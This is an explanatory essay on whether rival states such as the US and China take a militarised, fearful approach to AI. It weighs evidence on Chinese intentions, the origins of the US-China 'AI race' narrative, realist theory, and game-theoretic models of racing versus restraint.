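# Do rival states share a militarised, fearful approach to AI, and what does that mean for restraint?

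## What the disagreement is about

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, pick out targets and steer drones, and many governments expect more capable systems to bring them wealth and military power. The same systems also bring the risk of accidents, of wars that move faster than commanders can follow and, on some accounts, of machines that nobody can control. People who worry about these dangers ask their country to practise restraint, which means choosing not to build, deploy or use a capability it could have, either alone or by agreement with others. Others often reply that the country's rivals will not hold back. People who say this usually assume that the rivals are as fearful and as ready to use force as they are themselves.

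In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies, including his own firm Anthropic, to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then moves to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Reuters reported in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) that Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters on 15 September that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. Two days earlier, President Donald Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race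 mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and he wanted to keep the American lead. Johnson rejected a transnational regulator but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another" when they met later that month. The two men were partly talking past each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises this common problem in a dialogue where one speaker keeps proposing that both countries pause, and the other keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused.

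Critics gave the same reply to an earlier and stronger proposal, the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Officials and companies in both the United States and China also use this reply against ordinary safety rules, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes. In 2025, for instance, supporters of a ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states warned that without the ban the country would lose the race to China.

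### Two questions in one reply

The claim that rivals will go ahead anyway conflates two questions. The first is whether rivals take a militarised approach to AI, treating it mainly as a source of military power and seeing another state's progress in it mainly as a threat. The second is whether restraint depends on rivals taking that approach.

A state can refuse to slow AI development without fearing a rival. Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, saying "Development is paramount". Reading this refusal as a sign of military ambition attributes to Gao a motive he did not state, though he may have it.

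Fear can also lead a state to negotiate. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any government which understood how dangerous superintelligence is would want to join a treaty and help enforce it, "out of fear for their own lives". A government that fears the technology has a reason to want everyone to stop, but one that mainly fears its rival will build it first has a reason to hurry. The same briefing on how powerful these systems might become could therefore push a government either way.

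Outlook also affects how a government interprets an offer of restraint. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who saw Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal as serving the same purpose, to contain China. When the leading state proposes restraint, a state that is behind can see the proposal as an attempt to preserve that lead.

### What there is to restrain

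The claim that "China will not hold back" is incomplete unless someone specifies what China will not hold back on. These debates involve at least three different things, and a state may be eager for one and wary of another.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. They could give a military an advantage in battle, and they harm the enemy first, so a government has ordinary military reasons to want them even if it would prefer that nobody had them.

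Nuclear command is the system of people, sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders a nuclear attack. An error by a machine in that system could destroy the state that installed it, so even a fearful and heavily armed government has a selfish reason for caution. Several nations have given assurances that humans will stay in charge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

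The disagreement also covers the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some writers think that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues add that humans might lose control of such a system altogether, which would harm the state that built it along with everyone else. Restraint here mostly means limits on general-purpose models that private companies train and sell for civilian uses, so it requires giving up far more than a single weapon. It also comes in degrees. A government could forbid the training of more capable models while letting people keep using existing ones, or it could only require more testing between one model and the next.

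### How fear turns into a race

Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to feel safe make another feel threatened, so that it arms in turn. Suppose a state builds a missile defence to protect its cities. Its neighbour worries that its own missiles will no longer deter an attack, so it builds more. The first state takes the new missiles as proof of hostile intent and adds interceptors. Neither state wanted a war, but both have paid for weapons and feel less safe than before.

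In an arms race, states build up their weapons largely in response to each other. The security dilemma can produce one even when no state is an aggressor. A state bent on conquest can also start one, and the two kinds of race may look alike to outsiders for years.

AI probably makes the security dilemma harder to escape. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead. They also discuss the fear that AI could speed up AI research and let one state suddenly pull ahead before others can react. Some analysts worry that a state with such a lead could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures would prevent even a superintelligence from doing this. But Rendall and colleagues think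 that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a name for the whole AI competition. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and competing to build better chatbots is not an arms race, though the wider competition could include one in military AI. States may also have motives other than fear. One of the reviewed works compares the rivalry with the race to the Moon, where prestige drove much of the effort.

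States that want to stop or slow a race can turn to arms control, in which they agree to limit the weapons they build, deploy or use. An agreement may ban a weapon, cap its numbers, or restrict where and how states may use it. Because the parties are usually rivals, they want verification, which means ways to check that the others are keeping their word, such as satellite photographs, on-site inspectors and exchanges of data. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs that is sceptical of a pause, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze on AI if it could not confirm that Beijing was keeping to it. Most supporters of an agreement would grant that this question needs an answer.

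### When racing always pays

Two games from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, make the disagreement more precise. In both games, two states each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The games differ only in what a state gets if it races alone. Each cell lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

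| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so it does not have to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 4. Trust does not help, because if A fully believed B's promise to hold back, it would only be more certain of getting 5 by racing.

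In the assurance game, A still does better to race if B races. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by racing, so its best move is to do whatever B does. Both states holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone. Which one occurs depends on whether each state trusts the other enough.

The disagreement is about whether a state values being the only one with a capability at 5 or at 3. The value is 5 for a government that prefers this to a world where neither side has the capability, and 3 for one that mainly wants not to be at another's mercy. Anyone who argues that China's preferences will lead it to race whatever the United States does is claiming that China's value is 5.

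*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a "trust dilemma", because racing is so dangerous to the racer. Roussel and colleagues try to work out when this holds. In their model each state either pauses or races, and they assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the value of a safe win. If governments rate that harm low, both race, and this part of the model includes the prisoner's dilemma. If they rate it higher, they are in an assurance game, and if they rate it higher still, each pauses whatever the other does. When the winner gains less over the loser, pausing becomes rational at a lower level of fear, while near-equality between the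 two states favours racing. In some cases the leader pauses but the state behind it races on because it sees a chance to overtake.

As that last case shows, the two states need not want the same things, though the tables don't show this. If A's number is 5 and B's is 3, A races regardless, B sees this and races too, and both get 2, so one state that prefers dominance is enough to make both race. Because mutual racing is stable in both games, an observer can't tell which game two states are in just by seeing them race. Both may have a 3 while each believes the other has a 5, which the psychologist Scott Plous named a perceptual dilemma.

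The payoffs can also change. If B would soon discover that A was racing and then race too, A would get 5 only briefly before dropping to 2, so even a state in a prisoner's dilemma might keep an agreement. Verification is meant largely to ensure such early discovery. *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that this would be enough when a state believes its survival is at risk, because no realistic commitment would outweigh the stakes. Other critics dispute the payoff of 0 for falling behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in one kind of model would turn into military domination. If falling behind were worth 3 rather than 0, a state that valued racing alone at 3 would hold back whatever its rival did.

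### Three positions

One view is that rivals may not be as ready for violence as people who give the usual reply believe, and that these people are projecting, or assuming that a rival thinks as they do and wants the same things. Another is that rivals will act as any self-interested state would, whatever their culture, because no authority stands above states to protect them. A third is that rivals do share the fear but can still agree on limits, because each has something to gain from limiting the other.

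They disagree partly about facts. They dispute whether China and Russia have used force as readily as the United States and, if not, whether culture or only circumstance explains the difference. They also dispute what the three countries are building, and whether their programmes are similar for drones, nuclear command and AGI. Other disputed questions are how often rivals have misread each other's intentions or armed against weapons that did not exist, whether enemies have kept limits on weapons they both feared, and whether anyone could check such a limit on AI.

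## The case that rivals may not share the same readiness for violence

People who doubt that rivals are as ready for violence as the United States may mean any of three things. Some mean that states differ in "strategic culture", the scholarly term for a state's lasting beliefs about when force is useful or right, which could make one government slower to fight than another in the same position. Others mean that even a ruthless government may have little use for conquest if it mainly wants to stay in power and keep its economy growing. Still others mean that people who accuse rivals of being ready for violence are projecting their own attitudes onto them.

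Some of these claims could be true and others false. American officials could be projecting American ambitions onto China even if China does have those ambitions. And a state with a peaceful tradition could adopt a goal it can achieve only by force.

For AI, the claim about goals probably matters most. A status quo power, a state broadly content with how territory and influence are now distributed, would often have the preferences of the assurance game because it has no plan for domination that a new capability could advance. In its strongest form, the position therefore predicts that China would respond to American restraint with its own. China is competing hard today, but this does not refute the position, since distrust alone could explain it.

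### What China's leaders say they want

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), an article in the journal International Security, makes the most detailed recent case that China's goals are limited. It draws on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. According to its introduction, reprinted by Pekingnology, the sources were People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee; Qiushi, the party's policy magazine; and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. The three political scientists used software to track how China's stated goals changed over time, and closely examined three expressions.

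One expression is "struggle" (*douzheng*), which can sound like a call to fight. According to a reader's review on the website of the podcast Sinica, Kang, Wong and Chan found that the word overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty. Another is "the East is rising and the West is declining", which Xi has used since 2021 and which critics take as a statement of ambition. In *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a shorter version of their work for the magazine Foreign Affairs, Kang, Wong and Chan report finding it in only 32 People's Daily articles. They read it as describing a trend, and add that Xi often follows it with the third expression, that China has no intention of replacing the United States.

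They also analysed the 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States, and found that cooperation was the dominant theme. They read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and in English translation, and found no stated desire to be a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the rules for others.

From all this, Kang and his co-authors conclude that China's aims are clear, old and limited. Its leaders care most about keeping the regime stable, and abroad they care about borders, sovereignty and trade. Their territorial claims mostly date from the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, and have not grown as China became rich. China today covers about 9.4 million square kilometres, against 13 million for the Qing empire at its height, and Beijing does not claim most of the difference. It gave up land to settle its border with North Korea in the 1960s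 and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. They also write that China often bullies its neighbours, annexed Tibet by force in 1950 and will not compromise on Taiwan. But they think the American military build-up in the Pacific responds to a threat that mostly does not exist, and may create one.

The journal printed four letters about the article in its Summer 2026 issue, with a reply by Kang, Wong and Chan (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, *Correspondence*). According to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, accused Kang, Wong and Chan of picking evidence in a way that makes it easy to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou also wrote letters.

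Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall objected to relying on word counts. They pointed out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for "the United States" misses much of the hostility. It would miss a speech that criticised "certain countries" without naming one. This is a serious problem for the result about the 176 speeches, because a leader who names another country in public is often hosting its president or toasting its ambassador. It is less of a problem for the close reading of 290 speeches, because a human reader would recognise a euphemism.

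Their other objection concerns violence more directly. Ghiselli and Hall argue that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown", and they think the article seriously overlooks China's clashes with its neighbours. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu had made a similar case in Asia Times, that China could become more dangerous without expanding its claims. In his account, China inherited vast claims when it was too poor to enforce them, and now that it is strong it enforces them by building bases on artificial islands, harassing foreign ships and putting more military pressure on Taiwan.

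Kang and his co-authors had already discussed those clashes in January 2026, in Pearls and Irritations' *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*. They wrote that the South China Sea disputes are historical, that China's island-building does not threaten any country's existence, and that the military is unlikely to lead China's eventual solution. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* falls between the two camps. It argues that China's core objectives have barely changed since 1949, but that its strategy for protecting them has. If that is right, Kang and his co-authors could be correct about what China wants and still have shown little about how readily it would use force to get it.

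Roy also doubts that inward-looking goals make a state safe for others. He argues that Mao Zedong entered the Korean War in 1950 perhaps mainly because he feared that his new regime would not survive the political pressure of an American ally on its border. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China punished Australia economically for requesting an investigation into the virus's origins. In both cases, a government worried about its standing at home acted against another country. A party whose first concern is its own survival might likewise see an American lead in AI as a threat and act against it, even if it had no wish to run the world. None of the three expressions that Kang and his co-authors studied concerns AI.

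### What official words can show

Gruffydd-Jones (2026) raised the most basic difficulty in *Correspondence*. He welcomed the challenge to the consensus but said that the data show "what China says it wants". Kang and his co-authors had conceded that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argued that China teaches them in its primary schools, which at least shows what the government wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replied that a government may not believe what it wants its people to believe.

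A statement is evidence about a speaker's intentions only if a speaker with other intentions would be less likely to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks China is equally likely to be content or to want to dominate. A content China would deny seeking hegemony 95 times out of 100, and an ambitious China would deny it 90 times, because it would lose nothing by doing so. Hearing the denial should then raise the observer's confidence that China is content from 50% to about 51%. If an ambitious China would deny it only 50 times out of 100, the observer's confidence should rise to about 66%. So the argument is largely about whether an ambitious government would lose anything by making the peaceful statements China makes.

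Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, argues that the Chinese government's official messages matter. Repeating a message to 1.4 billion citizens in schoolbooks, party training and the evening news shapes what they expect and makes the message politically harder to contradict later. The newsletter also complains that many analysts believe Chinese leaders when they sound threatening but dismiss them when they sound peaceful. It would rather treat both kinds of statement as evidence and identify the few issues on which Beijing accepts coercion or, over Taiwan, reserves the option of force.

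The complaint about double standards is fair, but contradicting itself may do little harm to a government that controls the news, because it can also control how its citizens understand a war. Anyone taught that China never attacks others could accept an attack on Taiwan as the defence of Chinese territory. Roy adds that Chinese officials do not announce cyberattacks or the detention of political hostages in advance either, so we can infer little from their silence about an aim that would sound dishonourable.

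Earlier work suggests that official language does carry some information. In a preliminary draft, Wong (2022), who also co-wrote the article, analysed more than 10,000 People's Daily articles and argued that China raises the importance of a foreign dispute in its official rhetoric before escalating it, to win support and limit resistance. If so, the newspaper could help warn of what China may soon do in a particular dispute, but it offers less reassurance about China's long-term aims. Calm language in 2024 would mainly suggest that the party was not preparing to act that year.

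People who believe in Chinese ambition also have problems with their evidence. Lawfare examined the quotations Doshi had gathered, such as Xi's remark that China is moving closer to the centre of the world stage, and concluded that they do not establish a wish to be the sole superpower. In Pearls and Irritations, Minran Liu of the University of Queensland asks what would change the minds of those who fear China. They treat its military growth as proof of ambition, and they can treat its fear of containment as proof too. Liu argues that someone for whom every observation confirms the threat is assuming China's intentions rather than investigating them. Liu does not think that Kang and his co-authors are necessarily right, and that caution seems sensible. They have shown that China's public words give little support to the claim that it seeks world domination, but they have not shown that the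 claim is false.

### Who built the story of an AI race

Many people believe that Americans project their own outlook onto China, but less research supports the idea. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica podcast, introduced an interview with Kang and his co-authors by saying that America's China hawks "project onto China from their own experience" (Kuo 2025, *What Does China Want?*). The Quincy Institute's *What Does China Want?* similarly holds that American answers to the question in its title more often reflect the "hopes, fears, and insecurities" of the people giving them. Neither source tests the claim. To support it, research would have to show that people's beliefs about China are more closely related to their own habits than to what China does.

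In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They also said that the talk reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's own announcements. ÓhÉigeartaigh later went further, arguing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that actors based in or tied to the United States had built the story of a US-China race for AI dominance. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

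In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed this with a paper on technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. One of them, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, set out much of its material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Liu dates American alarm to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In meetings with American intelligence officers that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly claimed that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, and said his company could keep pace only with billions of dollars of public funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by the Senate about a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones.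 Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. Abiri found that Anthropic and Google also invoked competition with China in their comments.

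Companies have also used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China so that America would win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This suggests that at least some of them chose the policy first and then used the race to justify it.

Still, firms would have a commercial motive to repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the motive doesn't settle whether it is true. Liu grants that some advocates sincerely believe it, and the 2017 plan was a real Chinese document. Lobbying also differs from projection, because a lobbyist can mention China to defeat a bill without having any view of Chinese intentions. Liu does claim that American policymakers and technology leaders have projected their own fears and dreams of AGI onto China, but the lobbying record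 is better evidence of self-interest than of projection.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI the top recommendation of its 2024 report. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In the most direct check of the evidence, described in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, looking for the basis for this claim. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending the American programme, and no evidence that China was trying to build AGI. Helberg did not answer a request for comment.

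Lovely also looked at the 2017 Chinese plan that such warnings often cite. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of China's AI industry by 2030, which Lovely put at about $190 billion. A commercial forecast of the Chinese market for the same year, which didn't assume a race, was $155 billion. Lovely thought the target looked like ordinary industrial ambition. The commission also made basic mistakes about the technology. It referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and in one sentence it defined AGI as both matching human abilities and surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task.

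Such errors are a reason to distrust the commission's judgement about AI, but they are not evidence about Beijing. Lovely showed that in 2024 an official American body recommended a race to build AGI without publishing evidence that China had entered one. He said he was not ruling out that China was rushing to build AGI. His finding applies to 2024, and China's AI programme has changed since.

The story could also make itself true. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so. Liu describes one way this might happen. In the opening line of its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the United States declared a race for global dominance in AI. The plan came out while specialists were gathering in Shanghai for a conference, and a Chinese participant there remarked that the line made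 life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single comment that reached Liu through an American attendee, so it is weak evidence. But if American statements often have this effect, a claim that was false in 2017 could be true by now, and showing who invented it would no longer be a reason to disbelieve it.

### Claims of a peaceful national character

The Chinese government makes its own argument from tradition. Xi Jinping has said more than once that invasion is not in the Chinese people's genes, including in his speech on the Communist Party's centenary in July 2021. If this were true and affected how China behaves, its rivals would have little reason to fear its use of AI or anything else it does.

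The claim is weak evidence, because a government planning a war would make it too. A reader who commented on the Pekingnology article recalled that Imperial Japan described its expansion as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would protect Asia from Western imperialism. The claim is also hard to test, because the government making it decides what counts as invasion. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so by its own definition an attack on the island would not be an invasion. The claim has no biological basis either, since populations do not inherit foreign policies. The Qing dynasty ruled much of the same population as today's government does, and it conquered large parts of Central Asia.

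Chinese state media also use foreign scholars whose conclusions suit them. *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, publicised the study by Kang and his co-authors within weeks of its publication. The study should still be judged on its methods, but a reader who meets the argument in several places may be seeing one piece of research repeated.

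Critics of the argument from tradition say that it romanticises foreign cultures. The charge is fair when someone uses Confucian sayings or a long history to predict how a present-day general staff will behave. Such reasoning treats a huge and divided society as one person with a mild temperament, which is as mistaken as treating it as one person with a cruel one. Roy says that China has long combined a ceremonial language of moral conduct with ruthless strategy, and anyone who studies only the language will miss the strategy. Kang and his co-authors come close to romanticising in places. They write that Qing efforts to integrate Taiwan were not about wealth or conquest, and they stress that the island had no kingdom to defeat. This account leaves out how the island's indigenous inhabitants might have seen those efforts.

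The argument from goals does not depend on any of this. It requires only that ruling 1.4 billion people takes up most of Chinese leaders' attention and that a war could drive them from power, both of which could be true even if they are as hard-headed as American leaders. Graham Fletcher, a fellow at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects even this limited argument. He dismisses Beijing's talk of unique national characteristics and writes that "China is no different and can be expected to be no different" from other great powers. He expects it to act as a hegemon if it ever has the means.

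Most of Fletcher's examples, though, are of pressure short of war. China restricts exports of rare earths to Japan's defence industry, sanctions foreign critics, extends its laws to people abroad and spends heavily on friendly media. He also cites its military build-up in the South China Sea, where it has rejected international arbitration. These examples are good evidence that China uses its power to get its way, but weaker evidence that it would kill people as readily as other great powers have, because a state can be very coercive and still regard war as too risky.

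## The case that rivals will act as any self-interested state would

Someone who expects China to race for superintelligence may assume that China will do what we would do, or may think that anyone in China's position would race, whatever they were like. People often confuse these two arguments, but the charge of projection is only a valid objection to the first.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 article introducing a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*, asks readers to imagine how the United States might respond if Beijing was ahead of American labs and close to a decisive breakthrough. The exercise supports the article's warning that a state might threaten sabotage rather than let a rival reach one first. Concluding that China would do this because Americans would is projection. The argument is better if it rests on the fear any government would have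 of being at the mercy of a much stronger state, because it then applies equally well to France or Brazil. It even applies to companies, since the "they" in "if we don't build it, they will" can be Google DeepMind or OpenAI as well as China, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, points out.

People can still project their own views onto a rival when they judge its circumstances. An American who thinks superintelligence will settle who rules the world may assume that Chinese leaders think so too. If those leaders mainly see AI as a way to run better factories, the argument doesn't describe their situation. So the argument from circumstances requires evidence about what a rival believes AI can do, even though it requires none about the rival's temperament.

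### Why peaceful states might still compete

The argument from circumstances comes from structural realism, the theory that states compete for security more because no authority stands above them than because of their character. Kenneth Waltz set it out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Slenzok explains in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that Waltz borrowed the approach from economics. Economists can explain a market without a theory of each firm, and Waltz thought scholars could explain international politics without looking inside each state. For example, a shop whose neighbour cuts its prices must respond or lose customers, whether its owner is greedy or kind.

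John Mearsheimer built a harsher version in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), starting from five assumptions. No authority stands above the great powers to protect a state under attack. Every great power has some means of hurting the others. No state can be certain what another intends, and even a correct judgement may become wrong when a government or its aims change. States want above all to survive. They pursue survival rationally. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they give each great power reason to fear the others and to want more power than its rivals have.

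Whether a state should hold back depends heavily on how much it would lose if its rival did not. With the payoffs of the assurance game described earlier, it should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will too. If holding back alone would mean losing its independence, and that outcome scores −10 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 92% sure. Governments are rarely that sure about an enemy, so two states that both want peace may end up racing.

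Realists disagree about how much power states want. Defensive realists follow Waltz in thinking that states only try to keep the existing balance of power, according to E-International Relations' *Dissecting the Realist Argument for Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*. In Mearsheimer's offensive realism, states constantly try to accumulate more power, according to Snyder's *Mearsheimer's World*. On AI, a defensive realist would expect China to have roughly the preferences of the assurance game, and an offensive realist would expect roughly those of the prisoner's dilemma.

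Superintelligence could raise the stakes further by making global dominance possible. Mearsheimer thinks no state can dominate the whole world, mainly because armies struggle to project power across oceans. Tinnirello's 2019 book chapter, *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applies offensive realism to AI and global hegemony. It contrasts the hope that AI will benefit all humanity with the strong likelihood that states will use it for war. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter for the idea that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. Other states would then be subject to that state's intentions, and it would no longer have to guess at theirs.

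### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known AI version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his book-length *Situational Awareness*. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expected superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrence, partly by producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

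He expected China to start racing once its leaders understood what AGI would mean for their power, and thought it could catch up by building power plants faster than America and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. He wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), which is the realist premise that intentions are unknowable. But he then listed reasons to expect the worst from this government in particular, including mass surveillance and the detention of a million Uyghurs, so his case does not rest only on pressures that any state would face.

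Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because states would gain too much by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, and a side that cheated by building more would still have faced destruction. But if a few months' lead in superintelligence were decisive, a secret crash programme could let a cheat win outright. He therefore wanted America to have a lead of about two years, part of which it could use to make the technology safe. Once it was clearly going to win, America would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting American rules.

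Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes both that China would not start a preventive war before America won and that Washington would want a safety regime afterwards. They add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in America.

The plan still has influential supporters. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China go best when America is far ahead. But it puts the present lead at only "at least several months". Aschenbrenner had written that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, and the current lead may be closer to that than to the two years he wanted. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese projects.

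Others doubt that anyone can keep such a lead. Mark Leonard, a contributor to the 2026 collection *Geopolitics of AI*, expects AI to become a commodity that gives no lasting advantage to whoever had it first, according to Alnajar's review of the book. Hal Brands, who edited the collection, calls American advantage "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era", but also writes that first movers are eventually overtaken.

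The same fear of China has led people to other policies. The safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) that labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was being built. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI rather than on winning the race or slowing it. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too. This is plausible if Anthropic is right that Chinese labs stay close behind American ones partly by training on the outputs of American models.

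### When the RAND model predicts a race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expressed the structural argument as a mathematical model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In the model, two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive a payoff A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as loss of control or new weapons of mass destruction.

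Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. If the gain is larger than c, accelerating is better. Now suppose the rival accelerates. The country pays c whatever it does, so accelerating is better however large c is. Racing therefore dominates, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the rival does, when

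(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the gain from accelerating, the game becomes a coordination game, which works like the assurance game. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. The gain is 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a coordination game if c is 30.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Own payoff if c = 10 | Own payoff if c = 30 |
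|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 78 | 58 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 42 | 22 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 60 | 40 |

A country's culture plays no part in this result. But Abraham and her co-authors do not estimate A, B or c, so they have not shown which game the United States and China are in. Because they also assume that the two countries are alike and agree about the stakes, their model cannot be evidence that China sees AI as America does.

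The model may make holding back alone look worse than it is, because it assumes that a single racer creates the whole danger. A country that holds back while its rival races therefore gets no safety in return. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one, which would change the game. With the numbers above, if a second racer added more than 18 to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

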